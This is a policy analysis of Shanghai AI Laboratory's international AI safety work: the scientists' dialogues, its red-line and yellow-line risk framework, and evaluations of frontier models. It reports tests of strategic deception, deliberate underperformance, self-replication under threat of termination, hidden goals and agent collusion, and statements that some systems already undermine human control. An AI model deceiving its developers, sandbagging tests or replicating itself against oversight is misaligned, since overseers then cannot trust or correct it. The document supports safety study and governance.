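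The day after the dialogue ended, the laboratory announced SafeWork, a set of safety projects relevant to that third request. One, as Concordia AI describes it, explores formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) for code written by AI agents. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about safety. The laboratory must have started these projects well before the dialogue, so they cannot be a response to the statement, but they gave its scientists technical work as well as principles to discuss with foreign colleagues.

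### How the warning changed

Most of these requests had come up earlier in the series. The 2023 statement recommended red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement by Russell's research centre at Berkeley, quotes Bengio asking developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems. Safety assurance was also one of the three themes in Venice, alongside emergency agreements between countries and funding for research on safety and verification.

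| Meeting | Main message | Signatories from the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Countries must coordinate to prevent uncontrolled AI development | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines should rule out the most dangerous capabilities | None |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good | Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some systems already undermine human control | Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie |
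| London, April 2026 | AI is giving small groups the means for attacks that once took a state | Unclear |

The Shanghai statement differed from earlier ones mainly in describing AI risks as present. The Venice statement, as Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) summarises it, warned that misuse or loss of control *could* bring catastrophe for all of humanity. Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, found that much of it echoed earlier statements, but that the earlier ones had placed the risks largely in the future.

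The new claim is more striking when compared with the Beijing statement of March 2024, in which the scientists wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. By July 2025, many of the same people were reporting that some systems were able and inclined to work against their creators' controls. This seems to mean that developers had approached or crossed one of the Beijing red lines, and that no one had enforced it. That may be why the word "verifiable" is so prominent in the later text.

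### Who signed, and who did not

IDAIS lists 32 signatories for the Shanghai dialogue, 15 of them based in China. Two of the signatories, the research scientists Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, are from the laboratory.

The announcement of the meeting names eight prominent participants, and Zhou Bowen is the only one missing from the list of signatories. IDAIS gives no reason. Working for the state does not seem to explain his absence, since Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the ministry institute, both signed. Nor does a wish to avoid foreign safety researchers, since he talked with Hinton on a public stage the next day. The list may also be wrong. IDAIS's list for the Venice meeting omits Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the series who took part, although FAR.AI's page marks him as a signatory.

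The statement includes the names of two of the laboratory's scientists and lists the laboratory as a co-host, but it does not have the director's signature. There is no evidence that the laboratory adopted the text as its own policy. This matters because the laboratory trains large models, so the statement's first request, for compulsory evaluations and monitoring, would apply to it.

Few of the developers that would bear most of that burden were represented. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, signed, as did Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI. No signatory listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google, Alibaba or DeepSeek. ByteDance's head of research and Zhipu AI's chief executive had signed the Beijing statement, and Zhipu's chief scientist had signed in Venice, but neither company appears on the Shanghai list.

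### From Venice to London

The laboratory came to host the dialogue through Lu Chaochao, who had signed the Venice statement with a colleague, Yang Chao. In April 2025 Lu attended a conference on AI in Singapore, where SCAI (2025), the organisers' list of participants, lists him as the laboratory's "Lead of Safe AI". The list also includes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who has signed every IDAIS statement from Oxford to Shanghai. Some of the dialogue's regular participants had therefore met the laboratory's safety staff at least once, and perhaps twice, before the Shanghai meeting.

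The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose director, Robert Trager, had signed in Shanghai. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) does not mention the laboratory, but it names few participants other than the four founders, so someone from the laboratory may have taken part. We can infer little from the change of host alone, since the Berggruen Institute, the American think tank that was the partner in Venice, did not host again either. The Safe AI Forum has other partners in Shanghai. In March 2026 it organised a workshop on AI governance with centres at Fudan and Tongji universities, and Fudan University's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) does not list the laboratory among the organisers or supporters.

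In London the scientists shifted their focus from AI systems that deceive to people who misuse AI. In their statement, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, they predict that within a year non-state groups "with minimal capacity" will gain access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. They warn that biological misuse is "not far behind". Near the end, they say the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning of broader risks, including loss of control.

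The proposals are much more detailed than those from Shanghai. On cyberattacks, the scientists propose that governments and developers agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The delay would matter most for models with downloadable weights, because a developer cannot recall them. Developers would also give trusted defenders early access so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. On biology, the scientists ask for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and for tiered oversight, like the safety levels for biological laboratories. They also suggest filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of training data, an idea Sören Mindermann proposed at Shanghai AI Laboratory's own forum three months later.

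The London statement gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination, and it calls on leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to evaluate frontier models for cyber and biological risks. Both points are directly relevant to institutions like the laboratory, which already does evaluations of this kind.

The new focus may also be easier to discuss in China. After the 2026 WAIC, Graylin and colleagues judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support there, and that joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. There is no evidence that the organisers chose the London subject for this reason, and recent progress in AI hacking would have been reason enough.

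### Papers and shared authors

Contacts between scientists should eventually lead to joint research, and there is some sign of this. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, is a joint paper on research priorities for AI safety. Zhou sits on its steering committee with Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, all of whom signed in Shanghai, and Hu Xia and Meng Ling Yu, also from the laboratory, are contributors. The paper states explicitly that everyone took part in an individual capacity, which IDAIS leaves implicit.

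The paper involved some of the same people as the dialogues, including Hu Naying of CAICT and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, who both signed in Shanghai. But Lu had attended the Singapore conference three months before the Shanghai meeting, so the laboratory's connection with Singapore began before it hosted the dialogue, and it would be wrong to credit the meeting with the paper. Agreeing on what to study is also easier than running an experiment together, which would require scientists to share models, data or computing power.

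### Do statements that bind nobody matter?

The Shanghai Consensus is not binding. No government signed it, and no company has to report on it. Most of the people who signed it were already worried about AI before they arrived. The London text partly acknowledges this weakness by calling for thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". In July 2025 the scientists also asked for an international body. This was still only a demand 15 months later, when Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that hundreds of researchers had called for one with powers of enforcement.

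Defenders of such meetings often point to the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024) compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs discussed nuclear weapons. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The Berggruen Institute publishes Noema and co-hosted the Venice dialogue, so the comparison does not come from an independent source. It is still fair up to a point, because the Pugwash scientists could not bind their governments either. They were useful because some governments wanted arms control and needed technical ideas that both sides could trust. IDAIS can provide such ideas but cannot make governments want an agreement.

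The dialogues do reach officials. According to IDAIS, officials who met the scientists in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, though this is the organisers' own account and doesn't name the officials. The summary of the Shanghai meetings reports no response from officials. A year later, Xi Jinping spoke publicly about loss of control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American AI safety organisation MIRI, also quotes him calling for "early warning and emergency response systems", which sounds much like the agenda in Venice. But Chinese leaders have many advisers, and nobody has traced these phrases to the dialogues. Xi's meaning is also uncertain, though Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, took his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" as a possible sign of concern about design flaws in models.

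There is better evidence for slower influence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the CnAISDA network to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese experts then took part in international meetings and statements, including the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and helped build institutions in China. On this account, a dialogue matters more for what its participants do afterward in their work than for the text it produces.

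Shared terms are part of that, but they take more effort than a joint signature suggests. The official Chinese translation of the London statement does not quite match the English. In the English version, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Some damage is now "likely" in the English version but hard to avoid in the Chinese. These differences do not change the recommendations, but a slip of that size in a threshold for testing or delaying a model would matter a great deal.

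"Red line" is the term that has spread most widely. Participants in the Beijing dialogue applied it to specific capabilities in March 2024, Zhou used it at WAIC that July, and the Shanghai signatories asked for red lines that an outsider could verify. The signatories did not say how to measure whether a model had crossed one. The laboratory and Concordia AI published an attempt at a method the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended.

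## The risk management framework written with Concordia AI

The laboratory and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, and Zhou Bowen announced it in his keynote at the laboratory's plenary. The framework explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can identify and control severe risks. Concordia AI called it China's first comprehensive framework of its kind. The laboratory's scientists had previously discussed red lines mainly in speeches and joint statements. They now had a written procedure that foreign colleagues could criticise in detail, and accompanying test results.

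Two series of documents have confusingly similar names. The framework sets out the procedure, and its second version appeared in July 2026. A separate technical report applies the procedure to existing models. The laboratory first issued that report in July 2025 and updated it in February 2026 as version 1.5. The update is a new round of tests, but the laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, calls it "F1.5", which sounds like a new edition of the framework.

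### The six stages

Version 1.0 has six stages. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, keep the same sequence in a companion guide to the second version and describe what a developer does at each stage:

1. Risk identification: the developer lists the ways in which its model could cause severe harm.
2. Risk thresholds: it sets red lines and yellow lines for each kind of harm.
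3. Risk analysis: it studies the risks before development, tests the model before release and monitors it afterwards, to see whether the model has crossed a yellow line.
4. Risk evaluation: it places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Risk mitigation: it adds the safeguards that the zone calls for, and assesses the model again until the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Risk governance: it makes particular people responsible for all this, through risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability.

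AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean testing a model, but in risk management it means deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Model tests therefore belong to the framework's third stage, and the decision about acceptability belongs to the fourth.

At the first stage, the project page sorts risks into four domains by the source of the threat: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The page also counts a gradual weakening of human oversight as loss of control. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads through a society whose laws and institutions are not suited to it.

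The thresholds determine a model's zone, and the zone determines what the developer should do. A developer may release a green-zone model as usual, as long as it keeps monitoring the model. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

### What the two lines measure

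According to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the yellow line was meant to "complement and extend" policies such as the American developer Anthropic's. Models below the line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need more rigorous checks.

The framework defines a red line as an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line as a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to such an outcome. In the scientists' dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai, red lines had mostly been things that an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission. A tester can watch for that kind of behaviour but cannot safely produce an outcome such as an epidemic, so a developer has to test for the yellow line and then judge how near the model is to the red one.

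To draw the lines, the developer examines three things together, which the framework abbreviates as E-T-C:

- the deployment environment (E), meaning where the model operates and under what constraints, including its users, the rules that apply and the oversight available;
- the threat source (T), meaning whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a misaligned model;
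- the enabling capability (C), meaning what the model must be able to do, without additional safeguards, for the harm to be possible.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to give particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, the ones that most determine whether a harm can happen.

Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to release a model that is very good at programming, but worries that criminals could use it to shut down a region's hospitals. The red line is a prolonged loss of essential services. The threat source is a gang that has money and a motive but few skilled hackers. The deployment environment is an online service that anyone can use without proving who they are. The bottleneck capability is the skill to carry out an attack from beginning to end, which the gang lacks.

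The developer might then draw the yellow line where the model can complete a whole simulated attack on a closed test network without expert help. A model that solves only isolated exercises stays in the green zone, but if it completes the simulation, it enters the yellow zone and the developer has to add safeguards before release. The developer could check users' identities, block certain requests and watch for suspicious patterns. The model would be as capable as before, but the gang would find it harder to use those capabilities. If tests showed that the gang could still get what it needed and that no available safeguard would stop it, the model would belong in the red zone and the developer should not release it.

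The same model can thus be in different zones depending on how the developer releases it. This is realistic, since a capability that is dangerous in public hands may be useful inside a security company. But it also lets a company that wants to release a model describe its safeguards generously and place it in the yellow zone when a stricter assessor would have chosen red.

### Who wrote what

Both organisations wrote the framework, but there seems to be no public account of who drafted which part. Concordia AI says the laboratory released version 1.0 "in partnership with" it, which suggests that the laboratory was the senior partner. The division of labour on the technical reports is clearer. The laboratory wrote the 2025 report, with contributions from Concordia AI's technical staff. Version 1.5 of the report lists 21 authors, all under the laboratory's name, and mentions Concordia AI only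 in the acknowledgements.

Those 21 include several scientists who also take part in the laboratory's international dialogue, including Lu Chaochao, Shao Jing and Hu Xia. Zhou Bowen is also named on the report, though his name does not appear on the Shanghai Consensus. The report calls AI safety "a global public good", much as the Venice signatories had.

The laboratory brought standing and resources to the partnership. A Chinese company or ministry is more likely to read a risk framework from a state-backed institute than one from a small organisation alone. The laboratory could also run the tests, which take a lot of computing power for large models. The largest models in the 2025 report have 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Concordia AI has since built some testing capacity, including a platform that monitors risks in frontier models.

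Concordia AI knew the Western policies and the people who write and study them. It had been bringing foreign specialists to its WAIC forum since 2024. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) has an author from Concordia AI and others from Oxford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and Berkeley. For the companion guide, Concordia AI gathered ideas at a workshop in Paris and another in Shanghai, which it ran with FAR.AI. A state-backed laboratory would probably have found these informal contacts harder to build by itself.

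Each partner therefore seems to have gained what it lacked. The laboratory got a document in a form that Western safety researchers recognise, and Concordia AI, which calls itself an independent social enterprise, got a powerful Chinese co-author. Neither has published the terms of the arrangement, so it is unclear whether either paid the other or who had final approval of the text.

### Eighteen models in July 2025

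The first application of the framework, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered 18 language models. Eight were Chinese (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek), nine were American (from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), and one was French (from Mistral). Anyone could download 13 of them. The laboratory chose models of different sizes and generations, including both standard models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It finished testing on 10 July 2025 and dated the first version of the report 22 July, the day the Shanghai dialogue began.

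The seven risk areas cover misuse, loss of control and systemic risk. The fourth domain, accidents, has no tests.

| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Zone in July 2025 | Change in version 1.5 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Security exercises and autonomous attacks in test environments | Green for all models | 17 more complex scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusal of dangerous requests, spotting errors in laboratory protocols | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Not updated |
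| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in dialogue | Yellow for most models | Newer models and a possible defence |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure, deliberate underperformance in tests | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Effects of small amounts of bad training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Seeming to accept the developer's goal while pursuing another | Green for all models | Agents that expand their own memory and tools |
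| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy of itself without supervision | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Scarce resources and threats of termination |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together on fraud | None assigned | Not updated |

The laboratory's main conclusion was that no model had crossed a red line. The red lines mark outcomes so severe that a model could be quite dangerous without crossing one, so the yellow-zone results are more informative. Most of the models were already persuasive enough to need extra safeguards under the framework. For deception and self-replication, most models were in the green zone, and the exceptions were reasoning models, which developers were then working hardest to improve.

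The finding on biology and chemistry is the least settled. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and wanted more detailed study of the threats before drawing a firmer conclusion. A cautious developer would treat its model as being in the yellow zone until further tests showed otherwise. But the laboratory had not built any of these models, so it could only report the uncertainty and leave the precautions to others.

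The laboratory assigned no zone to collusion because it counts collusion as a systemic risk and judged that comparing capability and risk in a single model could not capture it. The framework's method works best for harm that one model makes possible. Fraud by many agents depends on how they interact, and each agent might pass its own tests.

Shanghai AI Lab also reported that safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually fallen in newer models. By Zhou's rule that safety should keep pace with capability, the industry was falling behind in those areas, and the laboratory was right to ask other researchers to look into the decline.

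### What changed in version 1.5

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas, evaluating 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight came from six Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu AI. The other five came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The second report included no models from DeepSeek, which had two in the first.

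The most important addition is the attention to AI agents. One new subject is what Liu and colleagues call "misevolution", in which an agent that saves notes from earlier tasks may learn an unsafe shortcut from them, or an agent that builds its own tools may reuse a faulty or malicious one. Written safety reminders gave only superficial protection against this. The laboratory also watched agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, as they used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found no clear sign that contact with other agents there made them less safe.

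In the tests of deception, models became dishonest in unrelated areas too when just 1% to 5% of the training data was misaligned. A company that adapts a model with its own data could accidentally make it less honest, and testing the model only on the subject of that data would not reveal the problem.

The newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than their predecessors. The laboratory's online summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, reports that between 82.2% and 98.8% of attempts to shift opinions succeeded, depending on the model. Larger models were not always more persuasive. Much of the new work measured how well models persuade other models, so these figures do not show that an AI system could change the minds of 90% of people.

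Version 1.5 also tested remedies. A training method based on 9,566 records of human behaviour taught models to resist manipulation. It cut the shift in their opinions by up to 62.36% without reducing their general abilities. In cybersecurity, the laboratory set one AI agent to find weaknesses and another to repair them. After several rounds, the defending agent succeeded about 90% of the time.

The cyberattack results are harder to interpret. According to the online summary, models could exploit simple weaknesses, but none completed a full multi-stage attack and all failed against professional-grade defences. Yet the summary's table gives three models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and MiniMax) a score of one third in the scenario with active defences. A note beneath the table says that only reasoning models succeeded there, although the laboratory classes the MiniMax model as a standard one. The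 discrepancy over defences matters because a developer might well draw a yellow line at this point.

The 2025 overview table had a column for the zones, but the equivalent table in version 1.5 does not, and the abstract and introduction don't assign zones either. A reader can see that models became more capable in several areas but cannot easily tell which of them crossed a yellow line. This is a loss because the zones connected the test scores to a decision about release.

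These results also do not describe the models of late 2026. In August, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### The second version and downloadable models

The laboratory and Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. It keeps the six stages and the two kinds of line. Tse and colleagues group its red lines under cyber offence, biological risks, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control presumably covers self-replication, scheming and uncontrolled AI research, which were separate areas in 2025. Their list does not include collusion.

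For yellow-zone models, version 2.0 relies on safeguards that a developer applies while running the model as a service, such as checking who its users are, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers use it. These safeguards fail once the developer publishes the model's weights (its learned parameters), because anyone can then run a copy on their own computers. Six of the eight Chinese models in version 1.5 had published weights, so the framework's main safeguards would often not have applied to a Chinese developer following it.

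Concordia AI addressed this problem in November 2026 in the companion guide by Tse and colleagues. It worked on the guide with the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, and the laboratory was not an author. The guide adopts the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but recommends a wider margin of safety. It says developers should assess what a well-resourced group could make the model do after further training, rather than how the model behaves at release. A capability that is tolerable behind a company's controls may therefore cross a line in a downloadable model.

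The guide also adds a fourth element, societal resilience (R), which is a society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Good cybersecurity and screening of orders for synthetic DNA both raise it. A model crosses the threshold when its environment, threat sources and capabilities together exceed what society can absorb. Open models may also strengthen R by giving defenders tools to adapt and run themselves. Tse and colleagues propose no formula for weighing these elements and recommend a "holistic judgment", so two careful assessors could reach different answers about the same model.

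The zones also change for open-weight models. A developer can release a green-zone model with open weights if the model would remain acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, for example to vetted researchers first. The developer should not publish a red-zone model. If a developer discovers the danger only after publication, it cannot take the model back, and other companies, hosting websites and defenders have to limit the damage.

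How closely a developer should check a model also depends on which models are already available. If the new model would be more capable than the best closed models, the guide calls for the most intensive tests and an outside audit. If it is well behind them, simpler tests are enough, because publishing it adds little to what criminals can already obtain. This is a sensible way to avoid burdening small projects, but many small steps can add up, as each release makes the next one look less significant. Tse and colleagues recognise this and ask developers to review the cumulative trend.

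The guide leaves out loss of control and systemic risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes them worse. That is debatable for loss of control, because if a downloaded model began to act against its users' intentions, its developer could not switch off every copy. The guide itself stresses that nobody can reverse an open release.

### Compared with Western safety policies

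Western developers began publishing comparable policies in 2023. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea that year, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The list includes companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

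The Chinese framework and other developers' policies cover largely the same dangers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most company policies focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. Several developers added harmful manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication in 2025, and the laboratory tested for similar risks that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control, similar to the list in version 2.0 of the Chinese framework. The clearest gap in the Chinese framework is radiological and nuclear weapons.

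Thresholds differ more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) contrasts the EU's AI Act, which classifies uses of AI by their risk, with company policies, which rely on capability thresholds. The laboratory and Concordia AI combine the two approaches by basing a model's zone on both its capabilities and its surroundings. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, Meta asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a particular threat scenario. This resembles the Chinese idea of a yellow line as a scenario, but Meta continues once it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they work.

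Western policies also differ from one another on how often developers must test, how much margin to leave before a threshold, and whether the final remedy is to pause development or delete the model's weights. The framework's red zone calls for suspending "development and/or deployment", which lets a developer keep training a model it has decided not to release. That could be a serious loophole for loss of control, because a model might cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

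The framework differs most from company policies in who makes the promise. OpenAI and Meta wrote policies about their own conduct, and the public can hold them to those policies. The laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a guideline for developers in general, so a company that ignores it isn't breaking a promise.

The framework relies on the developer's own committees and review boards, so the people who would halt a model work for the organisation that wants to release it. Western policies are similarly voluntary documents that companies write for themselves, but outsiders in the West have begun to check them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses company policies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and notes that legislation has started to refer to these policies. There appears to be no equivalent outside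 assessment of the Chinese framework.

### Convergence and its limits

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, read the 2025 technical report as a sign that Chinese researchers worry about the same dangers as their Western colleagues. He has good grounds for this reading, since the laboratory tested for deception and self-replication as well as misuse, and published unwelcome results about Chinese and American models together. To explain why an update was necessary, Liu and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

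The laboratory and British government testers share some software. For its 2025 measurements of general ability, the laboratory used its own OpenCompass platform to test coding, reasoning, mathematics, instruction-following and knowledge. It also used Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI safety institute that is particularly suited to testing agents. A scientist in London can use Inspect to rerun a test from Shanghai and look for the cause if the scores differ. Sharing software is a small step towards countries accepting each other's test results, although they may still disagree about which scores are too dangerous.

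Some of this convergence comes from borrowing. The 2024 paper on the AI-45° Law presents the yellow line as an extension of Anthropic's policy, and Concordia AI knew the Western policies well. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the list of risks is right than if two groups had reached it separately. Borrowing is no disadvantage for diplomacy, though, because officials and scientists who already use the same terms can spend their time on the thresholds.

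The framework's stages resemble older methods of risk management, which Western researchers have also been connecting to AI safety policies. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares company policies with formal standards. Saad Siddiqui, one of its co-authors, had signed the Shanghai Consensus three months earlier.

The laboratory is also a developer, which is a more awkward problem. It graded models from Alibaba, OpenAI and others that compete with its own Shusheng series, yet neither technical report lists a Shusheng model among those tested. There is no evidence that the laboratory skewed its results against a rival. Anthropic's model scored highest on the cyber tests in version 1.5, which could mean either that it is the most dangerous or simply that it is the most capable. But a tester that leaves out its own products invites suspicion. The laboratory could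 remove that suspicion by publishing its models' results on the same tests or by letting a foreign institute run them. The project page already links to a public toolkit containing the benchmarks from the reports, so outsiders can at least repeat part of the work.

### Whether Chinese developers use it

No Chinese company appears to have publicly adopted the framework as its own policy. Many companies have signed separate, less specific safety commitments through an industry alliance, but these do not require them to use the framework's zones or to stop at its red lines. The laboratory has not announced that it applies the framework to Shusheng either.

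Z.AI has come closest. Three of its staff contributed to the November 2026 companion guide, and it had already released its GLM-5.3 model in stages that August. Citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, the company first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings. It then widened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The guide recommends much the same approach for the yellow zone. Tse and colleagues use the release as an example of good practice, but they don't claim that Z.AI was following the framework, and the guide contains no promise by Z.AI to treat its next model the same way.

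Chinese models have undergone tests linked to the framework. The laboratory's 2026 tests included models from all six Chinese companies in version 1.5, and Concordia AI's monitoring platform has tracked frontier models through the year. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It is unclear whether the "key threshold" that several models had crossed by August corresponds to one of the framework's yellow lines.

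However, these grades apply only to models. A company could have a model in the green zone but no committee with the power to stop the next one, and nobody seems to have graded a Chinese developer on the governance half of the framework. Foreign use of the framework is also poorly documented. Zhou's page at Tsinghua University, which credits the report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but does not name any.

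## Membership of China's AI safety network, and the new intergovernmental body in Shanghai

China's official counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition in which Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of several members. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body, has also been based in Shanghai since July 2026.

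### How the network came about

After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, several Chinese groups hoped to become China's equivalent. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the idea's first public support to a June 2024 conference at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks it should cover. Contenders then set up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

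Singer and colleagues do not name the Shanghai contenders. The Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, which the laboratory and the city had announced that July, would fit the description, but there is no evidence that it sought the national role.

The coalition launched on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, chaired the event. He called the coalition China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent China in talks with the other institutes, according to his institute's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The laboratory sent representatives, but that account names no speakers from it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch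 as an attempt to join international discussions, since the international network of institutes had started without China.

The body's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. The Chinese name also ends in the word for "network" (网络), which describes the body better than "association", the word used in English.

### Who belongs to it

The eight institutions that the network names as its founders are very different from one another.

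| Member | What it is | Known part in the network or its subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University in Beijing | Supplies the network's address, phone number and many of its experts |
| Peking University | University in Beijing | No specific part reported |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Employs Zeng Yi, who also directs an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing |
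| BAAI | Government-backed research centre in Beijing | Tests models |
| The laboratory | State-backed research institute in Shanghai | Tests models |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Andrew Yao's research institute | Helped to organise the Paris launch |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Institute of the industry ministry | Tests models and promotes companies' safety commitments |
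| China Center for Information Industry Development | Institute of the industry ministry | Unclear; possibly administrative support, or a voice for industry |

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that the network's website lists Zhou Bowen among its leaders, along with Yao, Xue, Zeng, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua, has been the main public spokesperson. Four of these seven people work at Tsinghua. No public document appears to explain how the leaders make decisions, so it is hard to say how much influence Zhou has.

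The laboratory's technical work is a clearer contribution. CnAISDA does not test models itself, and Singer and colleagues name only three members that had done substantial testing by June 2025: the laboratory, CAICT and BAAI. Their tests checked for problems as varied as output that China considers harmful to its image and advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. The laboratory published much fuller tests of frontier risks in July 2025.

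### Still without staff of its own

Britain's institute began with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

Nothing published since then shows that this has changed. In July 2026 the network still described itself as a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue, and staff of Xue's institute wrote the report of its event that month. The network had some activity between the big conferences. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues, visited Xue's institute. *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026), published by the Institute for AI International Governance, says experts from CnAISDA joined the meeting. But an "expert from CnAISDA" may be an employee of one of its members. The network could have hired a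 small secretariat without announcing it, though a body whose main job is to receive foreigners would have little reason to hide one.

### Why China chose a coalition

To create a single institute, the government would have had to choose between organisations with overlapping expertise and different sponsors. CAICT, for example, belongs to a ministry, while the laboratory's main known sponsor is the city of Shanghai. In the coalition, each member keeps its own work and gains some standing from the shared title, and the government can still decide later who, if anyone, should test models on its behalf. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

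Paul Triolo, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, sees the same approach in how China manages semiconductors and quantum technology, where overlapping institutions combine research, industrial policy and standards. He thinks foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question.

The arrangement suits the laboratory reasonably well, because it has a recognised place in China's representation abroad without having had to outcompete Tsinghua. However, the laboratory cannot claim to be China's AI safety institute, and foreigners who contact the network will reach Tsinghua first.

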